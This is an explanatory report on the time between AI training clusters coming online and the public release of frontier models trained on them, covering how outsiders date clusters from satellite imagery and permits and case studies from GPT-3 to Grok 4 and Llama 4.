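# The lag between a training cluster coming online and the release of models trained on it

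## The two dates and the stages between them

On 2 September 2024, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at his company xAI, had come online. On 17 February 2025, 168 days later, xAI released Grok 3, a large language model it had trained on that cluster.

The cluster-to-release lag is the time from the day a stated amount of a training cluster's capacity comes online to the public release of the first frontier model that a developer trains on it. For Colossus 1, the start date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches ‘Colossus’ AI training system with 100,000 Nvidia chips* (2024), which reported Musk's post, and the release date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The source for the claim that Grok 3 was trained on the cluster is xAI's own launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025).

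Large AI models need buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Satellites photograph the cleared land and cooling equipment, local authorities publish permits, and executives announce milestones. Outsiders can't see a model until its developer chooses to show it, but they can use the progress of these buildings to estimate when a more capable model might appear, if they can tell how long the rest of the process takes.

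### Clusters and how to count them

A training cluster is a large set of AI chips on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and the chips exchange results throughout the run, so the same number of chips in unconnected buildings could not do the job. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI hardware, counts a system as a single cluster only if it stands on one continuous campus with high-bandwidth links throughout. OpenAI, however, trained its model GPT-4.5 across several clusters because the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as another example. A training cluster can therefore fill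 one building, a campus or several sites.

"Data center" is a looser term than "training cluster". Epoch AI applies it to one or more buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The buildings may have no network between them, and companies may use them for experiments or for serving customers as well as for training. Satellite photographs show a data center, so observers can only infer from them that it houses a training cluster.

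A cluster is online once its chips have power and can run work. Large sites come online in stages, so a start date means little unless it comes with an amount of capacity. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI counted two buildings in operation on 24 March 2026. Two more looked complete but weren't fully operational, and a sixth building still lacked its chillers. The two working buildings held the equivalent of about 255,000 H100 chips. By late 2026 the site's total was about 1.02 million.

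The H100-equivalent in those figures is a unit of computing speed. It builds on the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers rate a chip in FLOP per second. They measure a training run by the total number of FLOP it takes from beginning to end, and that total is the run's training compute. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts speed as follows:

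H100-equivalents = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the peak speed of a single H100 on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but only with a shortcut for data with many zeros, which frontier training generally doesn't use. By this measure, Colossus 1, with its first 100,000 H100s, had a peak of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second. At that speed it would perform 10^26 operations in under six days, though real runs fall well short of the peak. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest known site by computing capacity. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, not memory or networking, and Epoch AI advises treating them as a rough guide to size.

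### From base model to release

Training has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this comparatively simple process as the source of a model's intelligence, which other methods then harness. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

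Post-training covers everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. The largest part is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says models learn in this phase to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Post-training has no natural end, so developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

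One base model can give rise to several products, which makes it harder to match models to clusters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model known as Spud "a new base, a new pre-train" in a remark read out on the podcast CoRecursive, but many releases have no new base. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, may be one of them. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who estimates the size of unpublished training runs, guesses that it is Fable 5.0 with more training, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. If that is right, the release date of Fable 5.2 contains little information about any cluster that opened between the two releases. This report therefore measures the lag to the first frontier model trained on a cluster.

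"Frontier model" has two meanings. Epoch AI has counted a model as frontier if it ranks among the ten largest by training compute when it is published. The other meaning is a model at or near the best general capability available when it comes out. For years the two definitions covered mostly the same models, but they no longer do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and backslashN adds that the figure includes post-training. A compute definition could exclude some of the models whose arrival forecasters want to predict, so the capability definition is better for measuring the lag.

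Finally, release means the first day the general public can use the model, free or paid, through an app, a programming interface or a download. Use inside the company or by a few chosen partners does not count. The gap between internal use and release can be large. Anthropic's published charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reported on 5 December that the company had released none of them.

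Even with a public launch, the release date can be unclear. xAI described Grok 3 as an "early preview" that was still in training. Paying subscribers of the social network X had access by 19 February, other users had limited access, and business customers who wanted the programming interface waited some weeks more. The start date is also slightly uncertain, because Musk's post on the Monday referred to a system that had come online over the weekend. The 168-day figure is accurate to within a few days if "release" means the launch event and first subscriber access, but the lag was longer for business customers.

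### The lag as a sum

Between the two dates lie five stages:

lag = time to make the cluster usable + wait for a run to start + pretraining + post-training + testing and release

Making the cluster usable means turning powered chips into a system that can sustain a very large run without constant failures. The wait before pretraining then starts can be close to zero, because developers prepare during construction. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, recalled that the project began about two years earlier, when the team already knew a big new cluster was coming. The team also tends to start runs with many problems unresolved, which shortens the wait but moves some of the repair work into pretraining. A company can also lengthen the wait on purpose, as Anthropic has done by putting off a pretraining run until January 2027.

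The last stage includes safety tests and building the product's filters, tools and interface. It can also depend on a second set of machines, the chips that run the finished model for users. A very large model runs slowly or expensively on older chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* considers a hypothetical in which xAI and OpenAI had each finished training a model of about six trillion parameters by January 2026. Nesov estimated that xAI would have had enough of Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems to serve its model to everyone at a reasonable speed and price, while OpenAI would have had to ration its model or charge more.

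The sum is exact only if each stage begins when the previous one ends, but stages often overlap. Post-training can run on other machines, or on an early version of the model while pretraining continues. A run can also begin on part of a site. Nesov observes that a meaningful fraction of a new buildout is usually online several months to a year before the bulk of it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a cluster comes online on day 0 and can support a large training run from day 30. Pretraining runs from day 40 to day 130. Post-training runs on other machines from day 100 to day 160. Testing then takes 40 days, and the model comes out on day 200. The five stages add up to 30 + 10 + 90 + 60 + 40 = 230 days, but the lag is 200 days because pretraining and post-training overlap for 30. Now suppose the developer starts the same run on the first finished building, 60 days before day 0. If everything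 else takes as long as before, the model comes out on day 100. The lag halves because day 0 now falls after the start of pretraining, although no stage of training or testing is faster.

Overlap can be handled by measuring from milestone to milestone. Let t0 be the day the stated capacity comes online, t1 the day the cluster can hold a large run, t2 and t3 the start and end of pretraining, t4 the end of post-training and t5 the release. Then

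lag = (t1 − t0) + (t2 − t1) + (t3 − t2) + (t4 − t3) + (t5 − t4) = t5 − t0

The terms in this version always sum to the total lag. An early start on part of the site makes the second term negative, and post-training that began early makes the fourth term shorter than the work it represents. Outsiders can usually date only t0 and t5, and t0 only roughly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how developers build, test and deploy the most advanced models as limited. The four middle dates are among the details usually missing, so most estimates of a single stage are reconstructions.

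### Lag and warning time

How long the lag lasts is one question. How early a forecaster can see a model coming is another, and people often run the two together. The second quantity is the warning time:

warning time = time from the first usable evidence of a cluster to the day it comes online + lag

The added term can be much longer than the lag. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If usable evidence of a site appeared 18 months before it opened, and the lag matched the 168 days of Colossus 1 and Grok 3, the warning time would be close to two years. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has begun, which limits most of its view of the future to two to three years ahead.

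The warning time can also change without the lag changing. A company that builds faster shortens only the warning time, while one that tests for longer lengthens both. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of a laboratory's compute lengthens lead times by about a year, which would tend to give forecasters more notice of the largest projects without changing the lag. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which does lengthen the lag. Forecasters get no warning of this kind for a model that needs no new cluster.

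People who forecast AI capability will misjudge which cluster produced which model if they get the lag wrong. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. At that pace, by the time a model from the previous record-holder reaches the public, the record has grown about 1.7-fold if the lag is 168 days and about 3.3-fold if it is a year. A forecaster who assumes the shorter lag when the longer one is correct will credit today's models to clusters that had no part in them, and will then expect too little from newly opened clusters, or expect it too soon. Governments that hope to monitor AI development through its hardware have the same problem with higher stakes, because the lag is part of the time they would have to act. In backslashN's reading, McCandlish's figures are also bad news for international agreements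 that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a model near the frontier may now fit on a cluster too small to attract attention.

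## How outsiders date a cluster's start

Developers publish model release dates, so most of the error in a measured lag comes from the cluster's start date. For many large sites, the company gives no start date or gives one months later, so forecasters use an estimate from Epoch AI.

### Finding a site and estimating its size

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and commercial databases. These often name only a town or county, so its researchers search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Local records can also supply an address. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) used such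 records to place Microsoft's Fairwater data center inside a 615-acre campus developed by another company, QTS. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, but it looks hardest for the largest sites.

Researchers can tell a data center from a warehouse in satellite images by the equipment around it, which includes cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 arrive about every three days if the sky is clear. They show land clearing and new roofs, but researchers need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Epoch AI buys these sharper images and has only a few for each site, such as three for Fairwater Atlanta and six for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

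Outsiders can also use air-quality permits, which operators need for their diesel backup generators. The paperwork gives the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site, so the total is a fair guide to its planned power. It is becoming less reliable for the largest sites, where the backup can fall well short of peak demand.

The main route to a power estimate, though, is cooling. Computing equipment turns almost all its electricity into heat, so the capacity to remove heat limits the power the site can use. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

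IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

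Power then converts to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips. Epoch AI sets them at 1.74 in total for servers that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a building holds, so it assumes that the owner installed what it had bought about a quarter earlier. For one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, it estimates 103 megawatts of IT power, about 50,000 Nvidia chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly two kilowatts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

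The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a photograph doesn't show how hard the fans are running. In practice it has been more accurate. Epoch AI said in an earlier account of its method that its estimates were within 1.5 times the reference value wherever it could check them, and it now puts them between 77% and 118% of that value. It also expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within 1.4 times the true value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. For Colossus 1, its cooling calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published capacity of 300, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

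Colossus 2 was a fairer test of the general approach. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on the site on 22 August 2025 and inferred about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, later disclosed a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts in a share-sale filing.

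Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting it. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The method also fails at standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

### From a finished roof to a start date

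A power estimate indicates the size of a building but not when it began operating. Epoch AI estimates that date from the completion of the roof, which is visible even in the free images. It assumes that a building first operates 150 days after the roof is complete, the time it considers typical for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI defers the date until there is evidence of both.

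When Epoch AI has better images, it often departs from the default, usually by choosing a later date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the start of the first building to six months after its roof went on, and the second to eight months after. These dates are still judgements from photographs, so they can't confirm that 150 days is too short. The Wisconsin site is more informative because Microsoft gave a date. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* says that the first building's cooling units and generators looked complete from above on 26 September 2025, with some construction still under way around the building. Microsoft gave 16 April 2026 as the start of operation, more than six months later. The deferral rule would not catch a delay like this, because the unfinished work was not visible in the equipment.

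Analysts look for small signs that a cluster has started. Neat rows of parked cars suggest that staff have moved in, while trucks and loose materials suggest that construction is continuing. SemiAnalysis counted chillers at Colossus 2 in August, but that was not enough to date the start, because the gas turbines that would power the site were not fully connected in September. Epoch AI dates the first cluster there to 19 October, about two months after the chiller count.

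### Company dates

Companies use "operational" for different events, so a company's announcement doesn't settle when a cluster started. Some count from energization, when a building first draws power for its computing equipment. Others count from the day the cluster is first online, which can be later.

The possible start dates for Abilene span half a year. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering the first racks in June 2025. The first two buildings were operational on 30 September, according to *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live* (Oladimeji, 2025), which covered an announcement by the site's developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only the first building as operational by then, because a September photograph shows trucks and construction equipment still surrounding the second. It dates the second building to 24 December, based on the expected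 completion date in a state filing.

The gap between the satellite date and the company's date is larger for Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the first seven buildings, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in operation on 23 June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. Amazon declared Project Rainier, the larger program that includes the campus, "fully operational" with nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips. PPC Land's *AWS activates Project Rainier with 500,000 Trainium2 chips* dates that announcement to 29 October, four months after Epoch AI's start date.

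The two dates don't necessarily conflict. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Rainier is spread over three states, so an announcement that everything is running sets only a latest possible date for any part of it. In an interview that Epoch AI dates to 17 October, the head of Amazon's cloud business had already said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) implies an earlier start, around April, with seven buildings running within seven months of a construction start in September 2024. But Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024, so that construction date is doubtful too. The chips were running by mid-October. The June date is a reasonable inference from the roofs, but there is no direct evidence of computing at that point.

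Epoch AI and Microsoft give consistent dates for Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 14 October 2025 as the start date for the first two buildings, and Microsoft wrote in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the site "began operation in October". This agreement is only limited support for the satellite method, because Epoch AI also used company disclosures for the site. Epoch AI noted that one of the two buildings had looked operational earlier, but it waited for the second because Microsoft's design pairs them.

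Company dates can also be too early. In January 2026 Musk presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt facility, but Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to a secondhand account, 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI later estimated the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar problem at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation's analyst had contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue, so this check is not entirely independent of Epoch AI's methods, but the photographs are public.

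### Phases and thresholds

Even with perfect information, outsiders could not give a large site a single start date, because its capacity comes online in stages. Colossus 2 had about 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1.11 million in June, and Epoch AI's latest list has it at 1.48 million. Prometheus grew even more unevenly. In a table from June 2026, Epoch AI put it at zero in September 2025, about 92,000 on 14 October and 410,000 on 18 January 2026. If Prometheus is dated to October, its start date marks a point when it had less than a quarter of the capacity it had three months later.

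The lag depends on how much capacity must be online before a cluster counts as started. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024, 100,000 on 2 September and 200,000 on 17 February 2025, the day xAI launched Grok 3. Grok 3's lag from those dates is 190 days, 168 days and zero. The zero does not measure how long the model took to make. The best threshold would be the capacity the training run used when it started, but developers rarely publish it. A forecaster who has to guess that capacity should give the lag for more than one threshold.

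### Revisions and the remaining error

Epoch AI can revise its figures for a given day months later. Its June table put Prometheus at about 680,000 H100-equivalents on 18 May 2026 and 760,000 on 28 May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on 2 October, gives 419,000 for 18 May and only 536,000 for 31 August.

The revised notes cite electrical power as the reason. Meta houses many of the chips in weatherproof tents powered by gas plants next door. In the May photograph, a group of six tents looked structurally complete, but work was continuing around them and at the power plant, so Epoch AI now counts them as idle on that date. Infrared drone footage from 31 August showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents. About 69% of the neighbouring plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. Another dozen tents to the north looked finished but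 had no power supply yet.

How much this matters for a start date depends on the threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that Meta had released a model trained at Prometheus on 1 October 2026:

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Date reached, June table | Lag | Date reached, October page | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 14 October 2025 | 352 days | 14 October 2025 | 352 days |
| 400,000 | 18 January 2026 | 256 days | 18 January 2026 | 256 days |
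| 500,000 | 18 May 2026 | 136 days | 31 August 2026 | 31 days |
| 600,000 | 18 May 2026 | 136 days | 30 November 2026 (forecast) | −60 days |

The revision doesn't change the two lower thresholds, but it moves the highest by more than six months. A negative lag means the model could not have needed that much of the site.

Other corrections have come from people with inside knowledge. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its Prometheus estimate after an industry expert said that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. This cut the site's projected final capacity from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million. Later that month, a post by Oracle led Epoch AI to move its date for the next phase at Abilene from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Epoch AI also now dates Abilene's second building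 three months later than it did in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, where it judged both of the first two buildings likely to be fully operational on 26 September 2025.

Some current totals are still partly forecasts. Epoch AI's latest list puts Prometheus at 770,000 H100-equivalents, the same figure the October page had projected for 30 November, so it may be the earlier forecast rather than a new observation. Epoch AI also counts the last two buildings at Abilene, a quarter of the site's capacity, as operational from 1 November, because it expected them to take as long as an earlier building had from a similar stage.

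An error in a site's estimated capacity can also shift its estimated start date. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value in four cases out of five. It now estimates the first phase of Fairwater Atlanta at 388,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than it first did. By that estimate, the site passed a threshold of 350,000 in October 2025. If the true figure were 1.3 times lower, about 298,000, the site would not have passed the threshold until its next two buildings opened in June 2026, eight months later.

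Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be correct to within three months either way for record-setting sites, and within six months for others, in four cases out of five. The three-month range puts the start of New Carlisle's first phase between late March and late September 2025. If a record-setting site has no firmer date, a measured lag of six months could therefore be anything from three to nine months, and in one case out of five the error would be larger.

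## Clusters first switched on before 2025 and their models

Measuring a lag requires the date the cluster came online, the model's release date, and a match, meaning evidence that the developer trained that model on that cluster. In this report, a match is confirmed if the developer names the cluster, inferred if the developer doesn't but the dates and chip counts fit, and speculative otherwise. These grades apply only to the match, so a confirmed match can still have an unreliable start date. When the start date is missing, the best substitute is the latest date the cluster could have come online, which gives a minimum lag.

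### Microsoft's machines for OpenAI

Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI on 19 May 2020, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020). Microsoft described a finished machine with 10,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the computation in AI training, but didn't say when it had started running. By the end of the month OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced its language model GPT-3. According to the paper, which doesn't identify the cluster, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft".

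The match is therefore an inference, based on the supplier, the month and a rough calculation showing that the machine was large enough. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If the machine's GPUs were V100s, each with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and they ran at a third of that speed, the whole machine could have finished in about nine days. A tenth of the machine would have needed about three months. The calculation can't rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an earlier Microsoft cluster that neither company announced.

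The paper came out less than two weeks after the announcement, but the actual lag must have been longer. The paper already contained results for a fully trained model on dozens of tests, so OpenAI must have had the chips for some time before Microsoft mentioned them. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Demos Supercomputer Built with OpenAI* (2020) describes OpenAI's chief executive demonstrating a system at the same conference that wrote code from English instructions, which also suggests that the machine was already in use.

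The GPT-3 paper didn't make the model publicly available either. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis*, published in December 2021, describes GPT-3 as still restricted to a beta program. Measured to general access, the lag from Microsoft's announcement was about a year and a half or more, most of it after training had ended.

GPT-4 has a better match to a cluster and better training dates, but there is still no known start date for the cluster. O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023), in *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*, report that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed in late May 2023 that the company had built a supercomputing data center in Iowa exclusively so that OpenAI could train GPT-4. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* also links the Iowa systems to GPT-4 and quotes the OpenAI manager responsible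 for the partnership. This is enough to count the site as confirmed, even though the statement came from Microsoft, which owns the hardware, and not from OpenAI.

The number of chips is much less certain. OpenAI withheld all details of hardware and training compute from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a guide by the software company Klu, gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100s (about 7,900 H100-equivalents) running for 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, Epoch AI, 2025) uses the same duration, but both figures may come from one original estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence.

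OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that training ended in August 2022 and that the company began recruiting outside experts to test the model the same month. OpenAI was still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. If training took 90 to 100 days and ended in August, it began between late April and early June. LifeArchitect's web page *GPT-4* gives a start date of May 2022, though that is the site's own figure. The cluster must have been running by early June, so the lag was at least 285 days. Between 195 and 225 of those days came after training ended.

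The start could have been much earlier than that. Microsoft refused to say where the 2020 supercomputer was, but the OpenAI manager described Iowa as the place where the two companies' supercomputing work originated, so both machines may have been at the same site. Dating the site from the 2020 announcement gives a lag of 1,029 days for GPT-4. The 25,000 A100s that Klu describes arrived later, because the 2020 supercomputer had only 10,000 GPUs.

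Local records show that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water into its Iowa data centers in July 2022, around 6% of all the water used in the district, according to O'Brien and Fingerhut. The high figure is consistent with a large training run, but an outsider could not have used it to determine when the run began, because the supercomputer draws water only when the outside temperature passes about 29 degrees Celsius.

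### Meta's two clusters of 24,576 chips

On 12 March, Meta (2024) announced two clusters, each with 24,576 H100s. One used RoCE, an Ethernet-based network, and the other used InfiniBand. The announcement mentions "our ongoing training of Llama 3 on our RoCE cluster", so that cluster had already been running for some time. In a later company history, Meta (2025) says it built both clusters in late 2023.

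Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family, on the RoCE cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper Meta published with the model in July, confirms this and says that the training used at most 16,384 of the cluster's chips, two-thirds of the total. Meta trained the smaller models in the family on InfiniBand, so the run under way on the RoCE cluster in March was probably the 405B.

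The lag from late 2023 to July 2024 was between six and ten months. The range is wide because "late 2023" could mean any time from October to December, and because a company may describe a cluster as "built" before researchers can use it. Pretraining probably took less than half of the lag. The run needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second in the main phase, so 16,384 chips would have needed 67 days without interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that more than 90% of elapsed time was productive, which raises the estimate to at most 75 days. The run would have taken longer if any part of it used fewer chips.

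Measured from the day of the announcement, the lag would be only about four months. An outsider would have recorded that figure in July 2024, since the late-2023 date did not appear in Meta's history until more than a year later.

### Colossus 1, before and after it doubled

Colossus 1 is the only cluster of this period with a public start date, a confirmed model and a public pretraining end date. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reported the day after Musk's announcement that the cluster would train Grok 3, and that Musk had said in July that he hoped to release the model by December. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, at least 48 days later than he had hoped.

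In early January 2025, Musk posted that Grok 3's pretraining was complete and had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, and xAI confirmed this in its launch post in February. xAI had trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 H100s, so Colossus had nearly seven times as many chips. If Musk's figure was accurate, the rest of the increase must have come from a longer run or better use of each chip.

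According to Musk's post, preparation and pretraining took about four months of the 168 days, and everything afterwards took about six weeks. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in a similar time, 90 to 100 days, but then took more than six months to release it. The difference between the two lags therefore comes mostly from what the companies did after pretraining, and a forecaster could not have predicted it from the size of either cluster.

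Musk had also promised in September 2024 to double Colossus to 200,000 chips "in a few months", including 50,000 newer H200s. Epoch AI dates the doubled capacity to the day Grok 3 launched. This may be the day the public learned of the expansion, and some of the new chips were probably running earlier.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and said at the launch that it had used the 200,000-chip cluster, so the match is confirmed. The lag from 17 February is 142 days, which is a minimum if the chips were running earlier. It measures something different from the lag for Grok 3, however. Shilov had expected xAI to pretrain the next Grok on the enlarged cluster, but xAI described Grok 4 as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on top of Grok 3. The developer had a base model ready when the new capacity arrived and did not have to begin with months of pretraining. Even so, the lag was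 only 26 days shorter than Grok 3's.

### GPT-4.5 and the missing cluster

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was a very large model for its time, and a reasonable guess is that it was trained on H100s, the standard chips for large clusters in 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed which clusters it used, how large they were or when they opened, so any match with a particular site is speculative and the lag cannot be measured.

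A single start date would be doubtful because OpenAI spread the run over several clusters. The lag for such a run would best be measured from the day the last cluster it needed came online, but an outsider would have to know which clusters it needed. Someone who followed only the largest sites could have missed the run.

### Meta's 129,000 chips and Llama 4

Meta's next cluster was about five times as large as either of the earlier two. Meta's company history says that it emptied five adjacent production data centers and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months". Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025), which covers a talk by a Meta vice president, adds that the company dug trenches for new fibre, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

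Meta has not published a start date for this cluster. The bullet points at the end of Converge Digest's article date it to 2023, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The body of the article gives 2023 as the year of the 24,000-chip clusters, and according to Meta's history, this larger cluster came after them.

Read literally, two statements from October 2024 put the start of training on Meta's new cluster in the second half of that month. On 15 October, Meta (2024) wrote that "today" it was training its models on two clusters of 24,000 GPUs. On 30 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100,000 H100 AI GPUs", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*. But the blog post may have been written weeks before it appeared, and it may have listed only the clusters Meta had already announced.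 The later date is therefore safer, though it shows only that training had begun by then.

Zuckerberg expected the first Llama 4 launch early in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Next Llama AI Models Are Training on a GPU Cluster*. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, so the lag was at least 157 days. The match between the cluster and these models is inferred, because Zuckerberg gave the cluster's size but not its name. However, Meta is not known to have had a second cluster of more than 100,000 H100s at the time.

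On the same day, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Meta said it was using 32,000 GPUs to pretrain Behemoth, only about a quarter of the 129,000. Meta has not released the model, so its lag cannot be measured.

Leaving out Behemoth biases the record toward short lags. A table of lags can include only released models, and a model that runs into trouble is more likely to be late or never released. An average over released models will therefore be too short as a forecast for a newly opened cluster. The 157-day lag for Llama 4 also depends on how strictly "frontier" is defined. If Maverick was not close enough to the best models of April 2025 to qualify, the cluster's first frontier model came later or not at all, and 157 days is too short for that reason as well.

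### Late announcements and old buildings

The table below gives the best available dates for each case. "By" marks the latest possible date, so the lag beside it is a minimum.

| Cluster and capacity | Online | Model | Training | Public release | Lag | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer, 10,000 GPUs | By 19 May 2020 | GPT-3 | Finished by May 2020 | Beta access only until about the end of 2021 | About 1.5 years or more | Inferred |
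| Microsoft in Iowa, perhaps 25,000 A100s | By early June 2022 | GPT-4 | About May to August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | At least 285 days | Confirmed for the site, weak for the chip count |
| Meta's RoCE cluster, 24,576 H100s | Late 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | Probably under way on 12 March 2024 | July 2024 | 6 to 10 months | Confirmed |
| Colossus 1, 100,000 H100s | 2 September 2024 | Grok 3 | Pretraining complete by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 168 days | Confirmed |
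| Colossus 1, 200,000 chips | By 17 February 2025 | Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning on Grok 3 | 9 July 2025 | At least 142 days | Confirmed |
| Several clusters, size unknown | Unknown | GPT-4.5 | Unknown | 27 February 2025 | Unknown | Speculative |
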